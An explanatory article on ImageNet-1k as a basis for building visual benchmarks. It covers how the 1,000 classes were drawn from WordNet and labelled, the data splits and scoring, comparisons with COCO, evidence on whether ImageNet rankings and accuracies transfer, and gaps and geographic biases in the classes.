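# ImageNet as a source for visual benchmarks: what its 1,000 classes contain and what they can test

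## What ImageNet is and what the 2012 subset contains

ImageNet is a large database of photographs, each with a label that names something in the picture. Researchers use it to train and test programs that recognise objects. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) presented the first version in *ImageNet*, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014 the database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the yearly competition that grew out of ImageNet.

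Most papers that give a result "on ImageNet" mean a much smaller set than the full database, which is what the name properly refers to. For the competition (ILSVRC), which ran from 2010 to 2017, the organisers picked 1,000 of the categories. They revised the list twice and kept it unchanged from 2012. The 2012 set has about 1.4 million images and is called ImageNet-1k. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) still describes accuracy on ImageNet-1k as the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. It also lists about ten newer benchmarks that reuse the set's photographs or class list. Any new benchmark that does the same inherits decisions that a small group of researchers made before the middle of 2012.

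### WordNet and its tree of concepts

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton University designed for computer programs to read. Unlike an ordinary dictionary, WordNet has an entry for each meaning rather than each word. Each entry, called a synset, is a set of synonyms that share that meaning, usually with a short definition. For example, "church, church building" is one synset. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counted more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 meanings.

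A word with several meanings can appear in several synsets. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, give the example of "crane", which is a bird in one synset and a lifting machine in another. Both are ImageNet-1k classes named simply "crane". In the official class list, ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, they differ only in their identifiers, n02012849 for the bird and n03126707 for the machine. Code that uses the class list should use these identifiers as keys, because the names are not unique.

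WordNet also links synsets to one another. The most important link for ImageNet is "is a kind of". A noun synset usually has only one parent along this link, so the nouns fall into a tree, with general concepts at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Deng and colleagues trace one branch all the way down:

mammal → placental → carnivore → canine → dog → working dog → husky

The relation holds across every step, so a husky is a kind of dog, a kind of carnivore, and a kind of mammal. The husky, at the end of this branch, is a class in ImageNet-1k named "Eskimo dog, husky" (n02109961). WordNet also records other relations, such as a brim being part of a hat, but ImageNet's hierarchy is based on "is a kind of".

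WordNet had around 80,000 noun synsets when work on ImageNet began. The plan was to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, about 50 million in all. The project reached a little over a quarter of both totals. It started with twelve branches of WordNet's hierarchy, among them mammals, birds, fish, vehicles, furniture, tools and musical instruments. Mammals and birds supplied 2,042 of the first 5,247 synsets. Some concepts were hard to illustrate. The web had very few pictures of a "vespertilian bat", and a "two-year-old horse" is hard to show in a photograph.

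### How the photographs got their labels

For each synset, Deng and colleagues sent the synonyms as queries to several image search engines. Each engine returned a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, and the team estimated that only about one in ten showed the right thing. They needed far more candidates, so they widened the queries in two ways.

The ImageNet team added a word from a parent synset to the query if it also appeared in the target synset's definition. WordNet defines "whippet" as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets in those languages. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average.

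The team then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, to remove the wrong images. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one synset and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each image contained an object of that kind. The team wanted varied pictures, so it encouraged workers to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden, there were several objects or the scene was cluttered.

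Workers make mistakes and disagree, more about some concepts than others, so the team determined separately for each synset how many votes it needed. At least ten workers voted on every image in a small random sample, and the team used their votes to calculate the probability that an image with a given tally showed the concept. Two "yes" votes and no "no" votes gave a 97 per cent probability for "cat" but only 83 per cent for "Burmese cat", which rose to 90 per cent with a third "yes". Workers then voted on each remaining image until the probability passed a fixed threshold, so subtle concepts took more votes per image than easy ones.

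Each label came from the search query, and the workers could only confirm or reject it. They did not choose from a list, and according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), they did not know what the other classes were. If a search for "computer mouse" returns a photograph of a desk and enough workers agree that it contains a mouse, the label becomes "computer mouse", even if the mouse is small and the picture also shows a keyboard, a monitor and the desk itself, all of which are classes in ImageNet-1k. Kisel and colleagues reproduce a real photograph of this sort that shows objects from at least 11 other classes.

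So the original label, as distinct from the corrections that other researchers have published since, means that something of this kind is present. It does not mean that the thing is the main subject, or that no other class would fit equally well. (A check at the time found 99.7 per cent of labels correct, a figure that later relabelling does not support.)

### How the organisers picked the 1,000 classes

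For the first competition in 2010, the organisers drew synsets at random from ImageNet and removed by hand the ones they thought too obscure. They also required that no class be an ancestor of another in the tree. Since "husky" is a class, none of the six concepts above it on the branch can be one. ImageNet-1k therefore has no class called "dog", and if a model labels a husky "dog", its answer is true but not on the list.

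The rule allows classes that are not at the bottom of the tree. The organisers' competition page, ImageNet (2012), describes the 1,000 classes as a mixture of internal nodes, which have subdivisions, and leaf nodes, which have none. The organisers ignored these subdivisions, so the classes differ a good deal in breadth. "Weevil" and "mushroom" are each a single class, while the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier have separate classes.

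This safeguard rules out only overlaps that WordNet records as "is a kind of". The classes can therefore still include both a part and its whole ("car wheel" and "sports car"), or two near-synonyms that WordNet keeps in separate synsets ("laptop" and "notebook computer").

The list then changed twice. In 2011 the competition added a localisation task, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. This does not work well for a class such as "New Zealand beach", which fills the whole picture and has no clear edge. The organisers replaced 321 classes that year, removing ones that were hard to localise and adding others for which ImageNet already had boxes. ImageNet's note on the 2011 list gives synsets under "plant" as an example of those removed. This is part of the reason such a long list has so few plants, and it is unrelated to how common or important plants are.

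In 2012 the organisers replaced another 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell apart things that look very similar. Russakovsky and colleagues give the resulting total as 120 breeds, but the published list doesn't quite match. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, which prints the classes in order, the domestic breeds run without a break from number 151 (Chihuahua) to number 268 (Mexican hairless), which makes 118. Including the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog, which are listed slightly later, brings the count to 121. Anyone who claims that a test covers "the 120 dog breeds" should therefore state which identifiers it uses.

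Of the 1,000 classes in the final list, 639 had been in every edition since 2010. The other 361 are there because of changes made in 2011 and 2012, so more than a third of the list reflects what suited two competition tasks.

### The training, validation and test images

ImageNet-1k has three parts. Developers fit a model to the training images and use the validation images to check and adjust it. In the original competition, they submitted the model's predictions on the test images for the official score. The counts below come from Russakovsky and colleagues. A "box" is a rectangle that marks where an object is.

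| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Images per class | 732 to 1,300 | 50 | 100 |
| Class labels | public | public | hidden |
| Images with boxes | 523,966 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Images with boxes, per class | 91 to 1,268 | 50 | 100 |

The training images came from ImageNet. For validation and testing, the organisers wanted unseen pictures, so they repeated the search and crowd check on Flickr and other search engines and collected 150,000 new photographs. They said they would remove any that were already in the training data, and they divided the rest at random into a validation set and a test set. Kisel and colleagues note that this second collection took place up to three years after the first. The validation and test images should be very similar because they were split at random, but the training images may differ from them,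 since search engines and the photographs people upload can change a lot in three years.

In every image that has boxes, workers boxed all the visible instances of the labelled class and nothing else. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, only the strawberries have boxes. The organisers split the job between workers: one drew a single box, a second checked that it fitted tightly, and a third checked whether any instance still lacked one. The organisers left 3.5 per cent of images out of the localisation scoring because it was unclear where one object stopped and the next began, as in a bunch of bananas.

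Only about 41 per cent of the training images have bounding boxes. The share varies widely between classes, and the class with the fewest has boxes on just 91 images. All 50,000 validation images have boxes, 64,058 in total. Boxes also exist for the test images, but ImageNet's 2012 download page offers them only for a side task on dog breeds. In practice, anyone who needs a location for every image has to use the validation set.

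The labels of the test images remain hidden. In the Hugging Face copy, every test image has the label −1, which stands for "missing". To get a test score, a developer uploads a text file of predictions to a server that ImageNet runs. The file has 100,000 lines, one per image, each with five ranked guesses. The rules allow at most two submissions a week. ImageNet replaced the test set with an updated version in October 2019, so test scores from before and after that date may not be based on exactly the same files.

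Few researchers go to this trouble. Most report results on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone can download, and the "ImageNet accuracy" in a paper is nearly always accuracy on these images. The two-a-week limit keeps people from repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its test score, but no limit prevents them from doing this with the validation set.

### How to score an answer

The standard measure today is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first answer matches the label. The competition itself used a more lenient measure. A program could name up to five classes per image, and its answer counted as correct if any of the five matched. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images that pass this test. The organisers wrote it as an error rate:

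top-5 error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of images, Cᵢ is the label of image i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the program's five guesses for it. The function d is 0 if a guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. The smallest of the five values is 0 if any guess is right, so adding up these minimums over all images and dividing by N gives the share of images the program got wrong. Accuracy is one minus the error. For top-1, only the first guess, cᵢ₁, counts.

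The organisers allowed five guesses because each image has only one label, even when it shows several objects. In their example, an image labelled "strawberry" contains both a strawberry and an apple, and a program cannot know which of the two they want. With five guesses it can name both. Under top-1 scoring, a program whose first answer is "apple" is marked wrong even though the image contains an apple. Either measure suited the organisers because they were ranking competitors, and they found that top-1 and top-5 put the entries in the same order. That finding applies to the entries of those years, and it is little help in judging whether 85 per cent top-1 accuracy means that a model is wrong about 15 per cent of pictures.

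The organizers also tried a hierarchical error, which penalized a mistake more heavily the further up the tree the guess and the label shared a common ancestor. Confusing two breeds of dog drew a much smaller penalty than confusing a dog with a container ship. This measure again gave the same ranking, and they dropped it in 2012. It can still be used for a benchmark where the seriousness of a mistake matters, since the tree is still available.

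On the validation set, one percentage point of accuracy equals 500 images. Within a single class, one image equals two points, so a four-point gap between two models on "husky" is a difference of two photographs. Random guessing gives 0.1 per cent top-1 accuracy and 0.5 per cent top-5 accuracy.

### Three kinds of model that take the test

ImageNet-1k was made for supervised classifiers, which learn from the training images and their labels. The last layer of such a classifier has 1,000 outputs, one for each class, and the strongest output is its answer, so it cannot give an answer outside the list. AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, was a supervised classifier. It won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, more than ten points lower than the runner-up's, and by 2014 almost every team was using similar networks.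 A supervised classifier doesn't need the names of the classes, because it learns from hundreds of examples what each label covers in practice, including any consistent labelling mistakes.

An image-text model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, scores how well a caption fits an image. To use one as a classifier, the tester writes a caption like "a photo of a husky" for each class and picks the class whose caption scores highest. Researchers call the test zero-shot if the model was not trained on the dataset's labelled examples. The caption is then the model's only information about what the class is, so its wording matters a great deal. If the bird and the machine both get the caption "a photo of a crane", their scores are identical on every image, and the model cannot separate the two classes even if it can distinguish the two objects.

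Multimodal language models take an image and a question and reply in ordinary words. Researchers now give them the same test, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) uses ImageNet-1k in all its experiments. Without a list of class names, a model shown the husky may reply "a sled dog resting in the snow", which matches none of the 1,000 names. The tester has to either give the model the class names to choose from or decide afterwards which class, if any, the reply matches.

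## Deciding whether ImageNet suits a new task

A benchmark builder needs photographs, a correct answer for each one, plausible wrong answers, and scores from existing models. ImageNet-1k comes with all of these, which is largely why so many new tests start from it. Another source may suit the task better, and a result on ImageNet's photographs may not hold for others.

### What ImageNet-1k offers, and what COCO offers instead

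The most common alternative is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a 2014 dataset for finding and outlining objects in everyday scenes. Its original list had 91 categories, but the annotations in general use cover only 80. COCO contains 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images, according to *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026).

The number of classes is the clearest reason to prefer ImageNet-1k. COCO has a single class for dogs, so its labels can't be used to test whether a model can tell a husky from a malamute. If the test covers only everyday things such as chairs, cups and buses, COCO's 80 classes may be enough, and using them avoids ImageNet's near-synonyms.

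Equal class sizes are a weaker reason to choose ImageNet, because a builder can also get them from COCO by drawing 50 pictures of each of its 80 classes. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, so every class has the same weight in the average. COCO's full categories are very uneven. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) gives an average of about 27,000 labelled objects per category, but nearly 800 for hair brushes.

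A benchmark builder can use ImageNet's tree of concepts to choose the wrong answers for multiple-choice questions. For a question about a husky, the builder can make the choice harder with an answer from the same branch (malamute) or easier with one from a distant branch (container ship). COCO only sorts its 80 categories under about a dozen headings, such as vehicles and furniture. The builder could look up the category names in WordNet by hand, but would find few close relatives among them.

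*Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports that COCO images contain 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects on average, and that only 10 per cent show a single category. The ImageNet images in its comparison average fewer than two categories and fewer than three objects, and over 60 per cent show a single category. Those images come from a separate object-detection set with about 200 categories, so the figures do not apply directly to ImageNet-1k. In ImageNet-1k, Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one of the 1,000 classes in 33.3 per cent of validation images. Most ImageNet-1k images therefore suit a question with one answer, while COCO images suit questions about searching, counting or how objects relate to one another.

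ImageNet's original boxes are enough for cropping a picture to the labelled object, but they mark nothing else in it. ReImageNet, a relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, adds boxes for objects from all 1,000 classes, but only those a person notices straight away. Where five or more objects of one class appear together, a single box covers the group without a count, so a counting test has to leave those images out. COCO's annotators traced outlines, which also give an object's shape and area.

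Whether ImageNet suits a task depends on the annotations the task needs, as two tasks in *TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) show. The benchmark has 13 kinds of question that a model should solve by manipulating the image, for example by cropping or rotating it. For the jigsaw task, the team took 120 photographs with prominent objects from RefCOCO, a set of COCO images with phrases that refer to particular objects. They cut each photograph into a grid of between 3×3 and 6×6 pieces and shuffled them. This task needs no class labels, and ImageNet has plenty of photographs with one prominent object, so it would probably have served just as well. In another task based on RefCOCO, the model must estimate what proportion of an image an object fills. The team calculated the correct answers from the objects' outlines and made the wrong ones by adding or subtracting eight percentage points.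 ImageNet's bounding boxes could not have supported this task, because a box around a giraffe, for example, is mostly background.

In *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) chose a source for the training questions in each of nine visual tasks, and did not use ImageNet for any of them. They used COCO for jigsaws and for locating objects, a collection of artworks for artistic style, and a dedicated dataset for counting.

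ImageNet-1k also has conventions that COCO lacks. Most papers scale an image in much the same way and cut a square from the middle, so their scores are roughly comparable. Accuracies have been published for hundreds of models, so a benchmark builder can check whether a new test ranks them differently without first running them all on ImageNet. But the photographs have been public for so long that they may have been in a model's training data.

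### Two claims about other photographs

A benchmark can support a claim about how models rank on other photographs and still provide very little evidence of how accurate they will be. Suppose that one model scores 85 per cent on ImageNet-1k and another scores 80. The ranking claim is that the first model is also better at recognising things in other photographs. The accuracy claim is that it is right on about 85 per cent of them.

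In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) assess both claims with a method from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify what they infer from a score. The method is to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions that would make it valid, check the evidence for each, and narrow the conclusion to fit. They judge that the evidence on ImageNet supports rankings much better than accuracy figures. Most of the evidence they cite for rankings comes from photographs collected on the web, and results on images from other sources are less favourable.

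### Accuracy figures do not carry over

Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested the accuracy claim with the same classes but a different way of choosing photographs. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with their accompanying text. To get into a class, an image needed a caption that contained one of the class's names and was close in meaning to the class's name and definition in WordNet, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. Nobody looked at the images to choose them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

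Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on LAIONet when each class counted equally. They lost another 5 to 10 points when Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it appeared in LAIONet, partly because the models did worse on common classes. ImageNet's equal class sizes can therefore make a model look more accurate than it would be on the mix of objects found on the web.

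LAIONet's images do not seem to be harder to classify in general. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only about 2 per cent between the two datasets, although CLIP may have had an advantage because its text encoder was used to help choose the images. However, in almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's did.

Shirali and Hardt trace this to the workers who checked ImageNet's candidates. Let X be an image, T its caption and S the decision to keep it. If the decision depends only on the caption, then S tells us nothing more about X once we know T:

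p(X | T, S) = p(X | T)

When workers look at the pictures, images with the same caption no longer have an equal chance of being selected, because a typical-looking husky is more likely to get a "yes" than an odd-looking one. Two experiments support this explanation. In ImageNet-V2, a later re-collection of the validation set, the version with the least agreement among workers was about as varied as LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt also added an image-based filter to their own selection, and as they made it stricter, the chosen images became less varied, eventually less varied than ImageNet's.

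This gives a builder good reason to expect lower accuracy on photographs that were not chosen for being recognisable. There is no fixed amount to subtract, because the drop differed from model to model and would differ again with another collection.

### Rankings carry over to other web photographs

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6 and 80.8 per cent and tried them on 12 other datasets, including food, flowers, cars, textures and scenes. They did this in three ways:

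- They left the network as it was after ImageNet training and trained only a simple classifier on its final features.
- They continued to train the whole network on the new dataset, which is called fine-tuning.
- They discarded everything the network had learned and trained the same design from scratch.

They then converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a gain of one percentage point matters more near the top of the scale. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, while a rise from 50 to 51 barely changes them. Using the converted values, they measured the correlation, r, between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets. An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relation.

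The correlation was 0.99 with fixed features, 0.96 with fine-tuning and 0.55 when training from scratch. When training from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the five larger datasets but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

Kornblith and colleagues got the 0.99 correlation after retraining all 16 networks with the same settings, which few builders can do. When they used the versions that anyone can download, the correlation with fixed features was low and not statistically significant. The difference came from four common training choices, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to these choices. A small lead on ImageNet may therefore reflect training settings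 that reduce accuracy on other datasets.

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) went further by changing the classes as well. Its dataset matches ImageNet-1k in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but is otherwise as different as Salaudeen and Hardt could make it. They took the classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", from WordNet nouns that did not overlap with ImageNet's classes. They then used a text-only language model to select photographs from a later and larger LAION collection by comparing captions with class definitions. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A classifier trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97 per cent of the time.

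They then trained nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ran from 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet and from about 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot, so the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both. The relative gains over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and followed a line with a slope of 1.01. The researchers fixed the amount of tuning in advance and gave every design the same budget, to avoid nudging the results towards the order they expected.

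Salaudeen and Hardt argue from this that a benchmark's main purpose is to rank models reliably, and that it can do so even with noisy labels. The result strongly supports the ranking claim, but nine designs spread over 28 percentage points are much easier to rank than two current models that differ by half a point. The result also concerns designs trained from scratch on each dataset, which is different from downloading a trained model and testing it on new pictures.

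### Rankings are less reliable for other sources and for close scores

All 12 of the datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used came from the web, often from keyword searches on Flickr or Google. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, looked instead at images that people had collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 per cent, on six such datasets and tuned the settings for each one. Over the whole range, better ImageNet models generally did better. Among models above 70 per cent on ImageNet, most of the benefit disappeared:

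| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | name the animal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | grade eye disease from retinal photographs | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | detect skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | diagnose a diseased leaf | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

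The slope is the number of points gained on the new task, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy. With a slope of 0.05, a model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet scores half a point higher on the new task.

A flat line can mean that the new task is nearly solved, which is a fair reading of EuroSAT, where every model above 60 per cent on ImageNet scored over 98.5 per cent. The retinal photographs still left room for improvement, since changes to the training images improved results when better ImageNet models did not, and the winners of a public competition on the same data did better still. Restricting the comparison to models above 70 per cent on ImageNet also tends to weaken any correlation, but the 2018 study found strong correlations within an even narrower range. Fang and colleagues also reproduced the earlier result on CIFAR-10, one of the 12 web datasets,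 so their method probably does not explain the flat lines.

They suggest that the source of the images makes the difference, since a large model trained on web pictures has already trained on images like those in any other web dataset. The table only partly fits this conjecture. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, yet they have the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of cassava leaves have almost none. A builder therefore cannot judge by eye whether ImageNet rankings will hold for a new kind of image.

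*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, including CLIP and SigLIP. It compared the ImageNet accuracy of 46 models with their average score on nine ecology tasks, which ranged from identifying plankton under a microscope to recognising animal behaviour in drone video. ImageNet accuracy explained 34 per cent of the variation in the ecology scores. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.55. Among models above 75 per cent on ImageNet, it fell to 0.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.65.

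AIMv2 scored 86.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 36.9 on the ecology tasks. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of living things, scored lower on ImageNet (80.0 per cent) but averaged higher on ecology (41.7). DINOv2, a general-purpose model, matched AIMv2 on ImageNet and BioCLIP 2 on ecology.

Stevens estimates that, among these stronger models, the ImageNet ranking puts the worse model first in about 30 per cent of pairs. He uses the formula ½(1 − ρ), which would be exact with Kendall's τ, a different measure of rank agreement, in place of ρ. Because τ is usually lower than ρ, the true share is probably higher. But he trained only simple classifiers on fixed features, and Kornblith and colleagues found that rankings were most sensitive to training choices in that setting. Fine-tuning might bring the two rankings closer together.

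Even with ImageNet's own classes, a change of image style can reorder models with similar scores. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 networks that learned their features without labels. The top three on the validation set, DINO, SwAV and MoCo, were within 0.7 points of one another and kept that order on ImageNet-V2. On a set of art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, DINO fell from first to seventh and MoCo rose from third to first, scoring 24.4 per cent to DINO's 18.9.

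ImageNet also ranks image-text models in the same order whatever the task. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose such models without testing them, found that this single ranking doesn't capture how the order changes from one dataset to another.

The ranking claim is therefore reasonable for ordinary web photographs and models several points apart. For anything else, the safest course is to collect a few hundred relevant images, run a range of models on them, and compare the order with ImageNet's. This gives only a rough answer, since Stevens got a wide interval even with 46 models, but it would reveal a complete mismatch before the builder spends months on the benchmark.

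### Questions to settle before choosing

- Is the right answer the name of one of the 1,000 classes? If it is a number, an area or a relation between objects, COCO is usually the better start.
- Does the test need labels at all? For jigsaws or rotated images it may not, and newer photographs that models are less likely to have seen would be a better choice.
- Do the questions turn on fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog? ImageNet-1k has many of these in a few areas, so the builder should check the class list for the area in question before going further.
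- Where will the images come from when someone uses the model? If the answer is a microscope, a satellite or a camera trap, the test should use images from that source.
- How close are the models that the test has to separate? An ImageNet ranking is weak evidence about two models that are a point apart.
- Will readers take the score as the share of pictures that a model gets right in ordinary use? If so, ImageNet alone cannot supply the number.

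## Checking what the 1,000 classes cover

ImageNet-1k accuracy covers only what is on the class list, and each kind of thing counts in proportion to the number of classes it has. Papers often present this score as a measure of "object recognition", which suggests that a model can name whatever someone photographs. Before using the phrase for a new test, a builder should count the classes of each kind and look through the photographs in them.

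### How many classes there are of each kind

The official list is ordered by WordNet identifier, which keeps most related classes together. The counts below come from Hugging Face's copy, where the classes are numbered 0 to 999.

| Kind | Classes | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 398 | 0–397 |
| Manufactured things, including buildings, vehicles and clothes | 527 | 398–923, 999 |
| Food and drink | 45 | 924–969, except 958 |
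| Natural scenes, such as "volcano" and "seashore" | 10 | 970–980, except 971 |
| People | 3 | 981–983 |
| Plants and fungi | 15 | 984–998 |
| "Hay" and "bubble" | 2 | 958, 971 |

The second row includes a few things that people didn't make, such as "spider web", because WordNet classifies them as artefacts. Fruit and vegetables are in the food row. Of the 15 plants and fungi, seven are fungi and only two are garden or wild flowers (a daisy and an orchid). Acorns and horse chestnuts each have a class, but no tree does.

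The 118 dog breeds make up 11.8 per cent of the score, more than food, scenes, people, plants and fungi combined. A model that got every dog wrong and everything else right would score 88.2 per cent, while one that got only food and drink wrong would score 95.5 per cent.

A short script can count how many of the 1,000 classes fall under any concept in WordNet's tree. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) made this count for each concept because its experiment needed two very different halves of ImageNet-1k. It found 522 classes under "artifact", 410 under "organism", 218 under "mammal" and 118 under "dog", so more than half of the mammal classes are dogs.

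The remaining 68 classes were under neither "artifact" nor "organism", so the researchers sorted them by hand. They included "traffic light", "toilet tissue", "plate" and "cup". The last two are there because ImageNet-1k uses less common WordNet meanings, in which a "plate" is a main course and a "cup" is a kind of punch. A script that collects tableware from the artifact branch will miss both, so the class list is worth reading as well.

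WordNet's tree is also a poor guide to which classes look alike. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) calls it fundamentally unsuitable for that purpose and groups the classes by appearance and meaning instead. Coral fungus is in a group with sea anemones and brain coral. The groups vary a lot in size, with 17 snakes and 20 primates but three frogs. A benchmark builder can check claims about kinds of thing against the WordNet counts, and claims about telling similar things apart against these groups, which are available as code.

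### Ordinary things that have no class

ImageNet-1k has no classes for giraffes, toothbrushes, forks or scissors, all of which are among COCO's 80 categories. It also lacks classes for keys, pencils, books, ladders, tomatoes, carrots, rice, pigeons, cows and ordinary houses.

Some of these gaps follow from the rule that no class can be an ancestor of another. The list can't include "chair" because it has "folding chair", "rocking chair", "barber chair" and "throne". Most chairs that people own don't fit any of those four classes, so a photo of a plain kitchen chair has no correct label.

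Other gaps date from 2012, when dog breeds replaced some classes. ImageNet's 2011 list included a pocket calculator, a suitcase, a swivel chair, a safety razor and a raccoon. The final list has none of these, though it includes an abacus and a slide rule.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* describes a way to find gaps from the mistakes that classifiers make. It looks for cases where a model seems to have recognised an object that has no class and given the nearest name available. The procedure has three steps:

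1. Look up the visual group of the model's wrong answer.
2. Find the ten training images most similar to the photograph, as measured by CLIP. If none has a label from that group, stop.
3. Collect possible names from inside and outside the 1,000 classes, and let CLIP score them against the photograph. If the best name is outside the list, blame the missing class.

In one example, the label was "suit" and the classifier predicted "bicycle-built-for-two". Four of the ten similar images had labels from the same group as that prediction. CLIP's best-matching names included "safety bicycle" and "bicycle", but ImageNet-1k's only bicycle classes are tandems and mountain bikes. In another example, the label was "barrow" and the classifier predicted "shopping basket". The best-matching name was "shopping cart", which is a class, so the mistake did not count as a gap.

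The method relies on CLIP's output, and it can find objects missing from the class list only if they appear in ImageNet's photographs. It is still useful to someone who has read the list, because it identifies which gaps lower models' scores.

### Wild animals mostly from the United States and Europe

Specialists have examined the animal classes more closely than any other part of the list. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to check the wild animals, which fill 269 classes and so make up 27 per cent of the validation set. These classes cover 93 mammals, 57 birds, 40 land invertebrates, 35 reptiles, 20 marine invertebrates, 16 fish and eight amphibians. Another 127 classes are domestic animals, and two are extinct animals, the trilobite and the triceratops.

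Species from the United States and Europe are heavily overrepresented. Of the 25 bird classes that refer to a single species, 60 per cent cover birds that live in the United States and 48 per cent cover birds that live in Europe (some live in both). Only 8.4 per cent of the world's bird species live in the United States, and 5 per cent in Europe. Of about sixty eagle species, only the bald eagle, the national bird of the United States, has a class.

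A broad class name does not remove the skew, because the photographs can still show mostly a few species. "Jay" could cover 49 species around the world, but 62 per cent of its images show the blue jay of North America. Across the 32 bird classes that cover several species, an average of 52 per cent of images show species found in the United States. The share of photographs taken in the United States may be even higher, since many of the foreign cranes and macaws seem to be in zoos or kept as pets.

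Luccioni and Rolnick also describe a cultural bias. ImageNet-1k has 93 classes of wild mammals and 27 of insects, although scientists know of about six thousand species of mammals and a million of insects. This comparison is less troubling than the geographic one, because a test that matched the number of species would consist almost entirely of insects, and few people would want that. A better standard for a general test is how often people see an animal, which Luccioni and Rolnick also mention. ImageNet-1k does badly by that standard too, with classes for the indri and the hartebeest but none for the pigeon, the crow or the deer.

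The images also often show animals outside their natural settings. In five of the fish classes (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), 61.6 per cent of the images include people, often an angler holding up the catch. Many of the jellyfish are in aquariums. A model could do well on these classes and still struggle to recognize a fish in a river.

A benchmark builder who wants to say that a model "recognises wildlife" would therefore have to name the region and preferably the animals. For serious work on wildlife, a dataset made with biologists is a better source, partly because experts found that about 12 per cent of ImageNet's wildlife images were mislabelled.

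### Where the other photographs come from

Geographic skew is harder to measure in pictures of stoves or weddings than in pictures of birds, because an expert can often tell from a bird's species where a picture might have been taken. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) examined this skew in ImageNet and in Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs, and concluded that both may have too little geographic variety to represent the developing world.

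One of its tests used photographs of bridegrooms from different countries. A classifier trained on Open Images gave each photograph a probability of belonging to the bridegroom class. It recognised grooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. This does not show how an ImageNet classifier would behave, but "groom" is also an ImageNet-1k class, so anyone can repeat the test with one.

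The class list is less Western than these findings might suggest. It includes the abaya, kimono, sarong, yurt, stupa, mosque and jinrikisha. But a class for a thing may not include photographs from the places where people use it, and adding classes would not make the pictures of stoves or weddings more varied.

If a test is meant for users in several countries, the builder should collect photographs of the same classes in each country and report accuracy for each one. For household goods, it makes sense to do the same for richer and poorer homes, because a stove, bed or toilet can look quite different in the two. A single average would hide differences in accuracy between these groups, especially if most of the photographs came from one country.

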